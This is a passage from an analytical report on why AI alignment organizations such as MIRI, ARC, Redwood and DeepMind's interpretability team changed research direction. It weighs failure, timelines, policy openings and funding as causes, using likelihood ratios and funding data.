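The DeepMind interpretability team fits both arguments better than any other group in this report. It belongs to an AI company, and its new approach favors practical problems with measurable results, some of which could improve the company's products. But the team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders even though its work on them had produced steadily improving scores. Incentives may have influenced what the team chose to do next, but they don't explain why a linear probe outperformed sparse autoencoders.

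Company researchers may also be unable to publish all their reasons. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, recalled that the company monitored everything its researchers said in public and advised them to call talk of extinction unhelpful alarmism if they were asked about it. Changing this took months of internal argument, but conditions steadily improved afterward. In 2025 the interpretability team publicly expressed doubts about its own work, which suggests that researchers had become much freer to speak, at least about research.

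Apollo's new business of monitoring coding agents raises Ngo's concern more directly. Better monitoring makes agents safer and customers more willing to use them. Apollo needs revenue and now has investors, so it has a financial reason to emphasize the safety benefit. That does not make the monitoring harmful. Apollo's turn toward the science of scheming, by contrast, has no such obvious market.

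### How hard it is to change a scientist's topic

A study of scientists in general gives some idea of how strong financial incentives would have to be to change what researchers work on. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to persuade a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic.

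The exact price of getting scientists to change research direction is less certain. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft in which a change of one standard deviation, which Myers described as small, required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Council on Science and Health's summary, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, gives a premium of about 65%. The abstract of the published paper gives neither figure, stating only that the costs of switching are large.

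Myers measured how far a scientist would have to move from earlier work by comparing the wording of the scientist's past abstracts with that of each funding call, according to ACSH. The grants covered 2002 to 2009. Many recipients went back to their main interests once the money ran out. Myers also found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost to funders.

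Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has, an effect they call the "pivot penalty." A referee, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought other causes could contribute, possibly including delayed recognition for unfamiliar work or changes in what journals prefer to publish. The referee also thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting.

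Staying put can hurt researchers when their field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over 20 years. During that time, around 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat older methods at recognizing images, and much of the field switched to deep learning. Researchers who stayed close to their old topics published more papers, but after the switch those papers had less impact. Researchers who had been successful before 2012 were slower to adapt.

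These results are compatible. Hill and colleagues describe what usually happens across science, whereas Bao and colleagues describe a rare period in which a large part of the field's expertise lost value quickly. Alignment organizations went through the same period. MIRI's theory of idealized agents did not depend on deep learning, and in its 2017 program MIRI looked for an alternative to deep learning's main training method. As neural networks became more capable, MIRI had more reason to leave that program, even if that meant giving up much of its expertise.

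### What carries over to nonprofits

If university scientists want a large premium to change topic slightly, MIRI would have needed a very large financial offer to move from mathematics to public policy. It had no such offer, so it must have had other strong reasons. The comparison with university scientists is imperfect, because a nonprofit's leaders can change its work without changing anybody's interests. MIRI ended its agent foundations team and hired people who already knew about policy and communication. Much of the burden of switching fell on the researchers who had to find new positions.

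Those researchers then behaved much like the scientists whose grants had ended. Several members of MIRI's old team resumed work on agent foundations at Resolution, and Christiano returned to theory after his time in government. When an organization drops a subject, the people who know it best may continue working on it elsewhere once someone will fund them.

The pivot penalty is harder to apply because Hill and colleagues, like Bao and colleagues, studied influence within science and technology, and MIRI's policy work could matter enormously without being cited. But the penalty supports a concern Lisa Thiergart raised inside MIRI, that an organization gives up an advantage when it leaves the work it knows. A group that expects to be less effective at first should want the new work to be considerably more valuable than the old, and should have enough money to last until it learns how to do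 it.

Funding for alignment is far more concentrated than funding for academic science. The National Institutes of Health relies on panels of reviewers, while Moskovitz alone gave MIRI more than five times as much in 2026 as 350 donors gave in its December fundraiser. A single donor who changes their mind could therefore redirect a nonprofit much faster than a government agency could. Donors can also influence organizations they have never funded, if leaders avoid work they think nobody will fund.

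The sources of that money may be changing. A commenter on Ngo's essay asked who would benefit if Anthropic gave $5 billion to philanthropy the following year, and expected the money to go to people who already had status or had courted the donors. If gifts that large arrive, some organizations that evaluate or criticize AI companies could come to depend on those companies' money, which would give them a stronger financial reason to change course than MIRI had in 2023.

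## What evidence would distinguish the explanations?

An organization's decision to leave a research program fits all four explanations, so an observer needs other facts to choose between them, such as what happened just before the decision and what the researchers did afterward. If the program failed, for example, poor results should precede the decision, and the staff should not return to the program even if they have more time.

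| Test | The program failed | Time grew short | A policy opening appeared | Money and hiring pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened first? | Poor results | A surprising AI model or a shorter forecast | Interest from officials or the public | A loss of income, or an offer for different work |
| What would the organization do if it had decades? | Try another approach | Resume the old program | Stay in policy while officials still listen | Whatever donors would fund |
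| Where did its researchers go next? | To other approaches | To work with quicker results | Into policy, or to a new home for the old research | Wherever someone would pay for their topic |
| Did groups with the same timelines and a working program stay? | Yes | No | Only if they lacked access to politicians | Yes, if they had funding |
| What would reverse the change? | A new idea or result | Longer forecasts, or AI that speeds up research | Politicians losing interest | New money for the old work |

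The easiest test is to check the order of events, but it is weak because several possible causes usually come shortly before a decision. By the time MIRI turned to policy in 2023, its main program had failed, ChatGPT had appeared, and officials had become interested.

A good way to tell whether a program failed or ran short of time is to ask what the organization would do if it had decades. But an answer is easy to give, so behavior is stronger evidence. After MIRI's newsletter announced the departure of its agent foundations team (MIRI, 2024), one commenter argued that the value of a delay in AI development is its length multiplied by the rate of useful research during it. By that reasoning, an organization that lacked only time would have kept the team. MIRI's decision can also be read differently, though. Someone who helped the researchers look for a new home first considered the decision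 a serious mistake, but later concluded that the researchers would be better off running their own organization than staying in one with little hope for their work.

Comparing groups that expect AGI equally soon is the closest thing to an experiment. If they make different choices, something other than their timelines must explain the difference.

### How much a pivot shows

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose, for illustration, that an organization has a 0.6 probability of pivoting within five years if its program has failed, and 0.5 if it has only run short of time. A pivot within five years then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. An observer who started with even odds should move to 1.2 to 1, or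 about a 55% chance that failure was the main cause.

Raising the probability of the failure explanation from 50% to 95% after a single pivot would require a likelihood ratio of 19. If the probability of a pivot under that explanation is still 0.6, an organization short of time would have to pivot only about 3% of the time, which is hard to believe.

MIRI's history suggests that pivots are common, whatever the cause. According to MIRI, its founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003, to building communities around 2006, to agent foundations in 2013, to more engineering-heavy research in 2017 and to policy in 2023. If it changed course at a constant rate of five times in 23 years, it would have about a 66% chance of doing so at least once in any five-year period.

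| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Chance that failure was the main cause, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One pivot | 1.2 | 55% |
| Five independent pivots | 2.5 | 71% |
| Five pivots that all followed one shared argument | 1.2 | 55% |
| A return to theory as the deadline gets closer | 5 | 83% |

Five pivots give a ratio of 2.5 only if the organizations decided independently, and these did not. Open Philanthropy funded both MIRI and Redwood. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and often told applicants who didn't fit its own research to apply to Redwood. Christiano proposed Redwood's first project. If one persuasive argument spread through these connections and changed five leaders' minds, the five pivots provide little more evidence than one would.

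One pivot can also cause another. A critic of MIRI's 2024 strategy predicted that it would win little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research. If the critic was right, some later departures from research are just effects of MIRI's decision.

People discuss these organizations because they changed course, so to estimate the 0.6, somebody would also need to find groups whose programs failed but who did not change course.

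A return to theory would be far more informative than a pivot away from it. Suppose an organization leaves theory, AGI then starts to look even closer, and the organization goes back. If it left because time was short, it now has even less time, so the probability of a return might be only 0.02. If it left because its ideas had stopped working, somebody may have had a better idea since, and the probability might be 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 5, which is about as much evidence as nine independent pivots would provide. The return would support the view that the organization left because its research failed, but would count against the view that the failure was permanent.

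Christiano's return in 2026 is the nearest real example, but it deserves a lower ratio. ARC never left theory, and he has not said that poor results or a short deadline led him to go into government. He came back after ARC's research had sped up, as the failure explanation predicts. But he is not urging the whole field to follow him. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he writes that the large majority of alignment work should now aim at scientific understanding, which he thinks he underrated in 2016, and that a bit of effort should go to the most promising fundamentally new methods.

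### Who still works on theory?

To find out whether short deadlines drive people out of theory, we also have to look at the people who stayed. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the report behind the Shallow Review catalogue, estimates how many full-time researchers work on each agenda. Its estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 people. It estimates 1 to 10 people for ARC's agenda, 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda (which includes Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism), and 5 to 10 for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a safety method would succeed given enough data and training. Arb gives no figure for agent foundations, although it lists ten pieces of work from 2025.

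Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model until its outputs improve. That is more than six times the upper estimate for the eight theoretical agendas combined.

These numbers are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and some researchers appear under more than one agenda. Abram Demski, for example, is listed under both agent foundations and the study of how self-modifying systems keep their goals. The range is so wide that theory could double in size without anyone noticing.

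Worst-case work includes more than theory. Arb also lists guaranteed-safe AI of the kind ARIA funds (10 to 100 people) and research on how structures form in a network during training (10 to 50 people) as targeting the worst case. Adding these brings the total to between 34 and 223 people.

Shallow Review's link counts don't establish whether theoretical work is shrinking. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but it attributes the increase partly to a more thorough search. There is no comparable count from 2020, before MIRI gave up its main program. The 2025 figures are already out of date, since Resolution has hired several of MIRI's former theorists and Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly.

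### Who pays for it?

Shallow Review does not collate public funding figures, so the total spent on theory is unknown. It does name the funders of some agendas. Kosoy's agenda, for example, gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

The largest recent source of new money is UK AISI's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had reached £27 million when the first grants went out, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and ARIA also back the project. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft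 join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the winners came from only 8 countries.

£27 million is a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. At the article's exchange rate, £27 million is about $36 million, or three times as much.

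Only part of the funding goes to theory. UK AISI chose topics it thinks the AI safety community underrates, including AI control as well as alignment. Among the projects it highlights, economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and what an AI remembers could shape its behavior. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make them easier to steer. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

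AISI and MIRI drew opposite conclusions from a short deadline. In the UK government press release announcing the project, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and said that progress was not fast enough relative to the pace of AI development. MIRI's leaders gave much the same reason for making research their third priority. But AISI could pay hundreds of new people to try different ideas, while MIRI had to decide what a small staff should do.

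Money seems to affect where theorists work, and perhaps whether they can work at all. When MIRI's team left in 2024, several former members applied for a grant through a new network called AFFINE but got relatively little. Demski had been out of a job for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* and asked readers for small regular donations through Patreon. Two years later he was doing much the same research for a new employer, Resolution, as the financial explanation predicts. His continuing the research is also evidence that he, at least, never thought the program had failed.

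The new funding may not last. In February 2026 AISI promised to open another round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. If the researchers on the 60 projects drop alignment once their grants end, as many scientists in Myers's study dropped their targeted topics, the fund will have paid for their time without changing what they want to study.

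### Why the people who stay are more hopeful

Suppose 100 theorists study an approach whose true chance of success is 5%. Twenty of them estimate 1%, sixty estimate 5% and twenty estimate 9%, so on average they are right. Now everyone whose estimate is below 8% leaves. The twenty who remain all estimate 9%, nearly double the true chance, even though no one has changed their mind or been dishonest. Interviewing only the people who left would give an average estimate of 4%.

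Christiano, who leads ARC's program, gives it a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, while Matolcsi, who quit, gave it roughly 0%. We should expect the person who stayed to be more hopeful whoever is right, so the survival of theoretical work in 2026 shows only that some people still believe in it.

Whole agendas also disappear from the public record when a group closes without explaining why. Shallow Review helps by listing dead agendas in a "graveyard" and, separately, active organizations with no public technical output that year. A study that followed these groups as well as the successful ones would have a much better comparison group.

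Resolution is the best available comparison with MIRI, since Resolution's agent foundations team has similar views about how much time is left but still does theory. This suggests that the two organizations chose differently because they had different levels of confidence in the approach, though Resolution also hopes that AI will speed up the work.

MIRI may already have better data, because it polled its researchers in the fall of 2023, while the agent foundations team still worked there. If the people who later continued with theory had expected AGI much later than their leaders did, timelines would explain their different choices, but not if both groups had given similar dates. However, MIRI published only summary figures and did not indicate which team the one outlier, whose estimate was 52 years, was on.

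### How far to trust the stated reasons

Organizations usually explain a change of course in documents that also have another purpose. MIRI wants governments to halt AI development, and its case is stronger if people believe that alignment research has run out of time. Christiano's announcement of his return advertises two jobs at ARC, so he had reason to present the program as promising. The stated reasons may still be true, but each organization benefits from giving them.

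An organization's explanation is more credible when it is embarrassing to give. MIRI gained nothing with donors by writing that its research had largely failed, and Redwood retracted the positive tone of its first announcement when it did not have to. MIRI also published Lisa Thiergart's disagreement with its new priorities in the document that announced them, which an organization hiding an internal dispute would not do.

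Commenters on MIRI's 2024 update disagreed about how candid the organization is. One, judging by the votes on a sarcastic comment, thought that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public statements as trusted them. Another replied that even people who disagree with MIRI usually find it candid. The sarcastic comment was about a mock strategy update from 2022 in which Yudkowsky wrote of dying with dignity, a post the second commenter called needlessly confusing but not dishonest. The post records how hopeless he felt in 2022, between the failed program and the turn to policy, but it was partly a joke, so it is hard to know how literally to take it.

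Even an honest leader may be unable to tell the two reasons apart. Someone who has watched a project struggle while AI improved has formed a single impression from both, and "we won't finish in time" describes it accurately.

### Records that would help

- Dated internal forecasts. MIRI's 2023 poll is useful but late. Yudkowsky's interview and *TIME* article had already appeared by then, and in October of that year MIRI (2023) announced that research was no longer its top priority, "at least for the foreseeable future." Polls from 2020 and 2022 would show whether its researchers' timelines shortened before the decision or after it.
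- Estimates for several deadlines. Leaders could state the chance that their program succeeds in 10, 30 and 50 years. A MIRI staff member came close to this in 2024, with a grid that sorted projects by whether they were alignment work and whether they would be worthwhile with or without a pause. Another commenter asked what alignment work would belong in it. If many projects were worthwhile only with a pause, MIRI's main problem would be time. If almost none were, it would be a shortage of good ideas.
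- Stopping rules that an organization sets in advance. ARC has the nearest thing to one. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training itself. Such a rule also needs a judge. He said that explaining ARC's AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and a commenter replied that a private tool of their own could already calculate the accuracy of the 432-parameter one exactly from its weights. ARC would have to say whether that counts as an explanation.
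- Budgets by program. MIRI's total spending is public, but it would be more useful to know how much went to each line of research in each year. Rejected grant applications would help as well. AISI turned down more than 700, and the share that proposed theory would show whether the field is short of money or of people with ideas.
- Interviews with people who left. Several of Conjecture's interpretability researchers and ARIA's unsuccessful applicants know things that the official accounts omit. An interviewer should put the same questions to people who stayed, since those who leave have their own reasons to think they were right.

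Organizations could collect most of this evidence with little effort if they started before the next difficult decision. A forecast reconstructed three years later is much less useful, because everyone involved knows what happened.

### Scoring the cases

The table applies four of the tests to each case. It omits the comparison between groups with the same timelines because that comparison needs more than one organization.

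| Case | What came first | If it had decades | Where researchers went | Reversal so far | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI drops its main program, 2020 | Poor results | Missing | Several stayed to try to rescue it | None, even with new money | Failure, made worse by a short deadline |
| MIRI turns to policy, 2023 | A failed program, then public interest | Its founder and Soares favor human enhancement | Several resumed theory elsewhere | None, even with new money | Policy opening, after a failure |
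| Redwood | A failed test | Missing | Missing | None known | Failure, though not for its later move to AI control |
| Conjecture | Weak results | Missing | Many left; at least one continued interpretability | Missing | Failure; money for its products |
| DeepMind's team | A failed comparison | Would still want practical tests | To more practical problems | Too early to tell | Failure |
| ARIA | Surprising AI models | Would probably have funded the specialised AI | Missing | Too early to tell | Short deadline |
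| Apollo | Evaluations that could not predict future models | Missing | One research leader left | Too early to tell | None of the four |
| Christiano's return to ARC, 2026 | Faster research progress | Missing | From government back to theory | Too early to tell | Research progress, not the deadline |

Failure has the most support, but the table probably exaggerates its role because failure often leaves more evidence than other causes. A failed experiment often results in a public paper, while a leader who privately moves a forecast from 2045 to 2032 may leave no record. Informal pressure from a donor is just as hard to see.

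The gaps in the column about decades matter most because that test best separates a lack of progress from a lack of time. Only MIRI's leaders and the DeepMind team have said much on this question. The entry for ARIA is an inference from Dalrymple's account. Even a short statement from Redwood in 2022 about what it would have done with thirty more years would be more useful than another analysis of its classifier.

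MIRI's case is the best test of reversal because its finances changed so much. After the donations of late 2025 and early 2026, MIRI wrote that it could be much more confident about hiring and "enacting ambitious plans." It could have used the money to rebuild a research team, but what it posted up to October 2026 was still mostly policy and communication work, including a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of its book. A lack of money therefore probably did not keep it out of research. Its timelines have not lengthened and politicians have not lost interest, so nobody has yet seen what MIRI would do if either happened.

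ARC may provide the next useful evidence. Christiano thinks a failure could become clear within 6 to 12 months, a period that will be over by the end of 2027. If ARC then abandons the program because its methods cannot explain small trained networks, failure will be a much better explanation than it was for MIRI in 2020, because Christiano described the test beforehand. If he leaves while ARC is still making progress, the first explanations to consider will be the deadline, politics or money.
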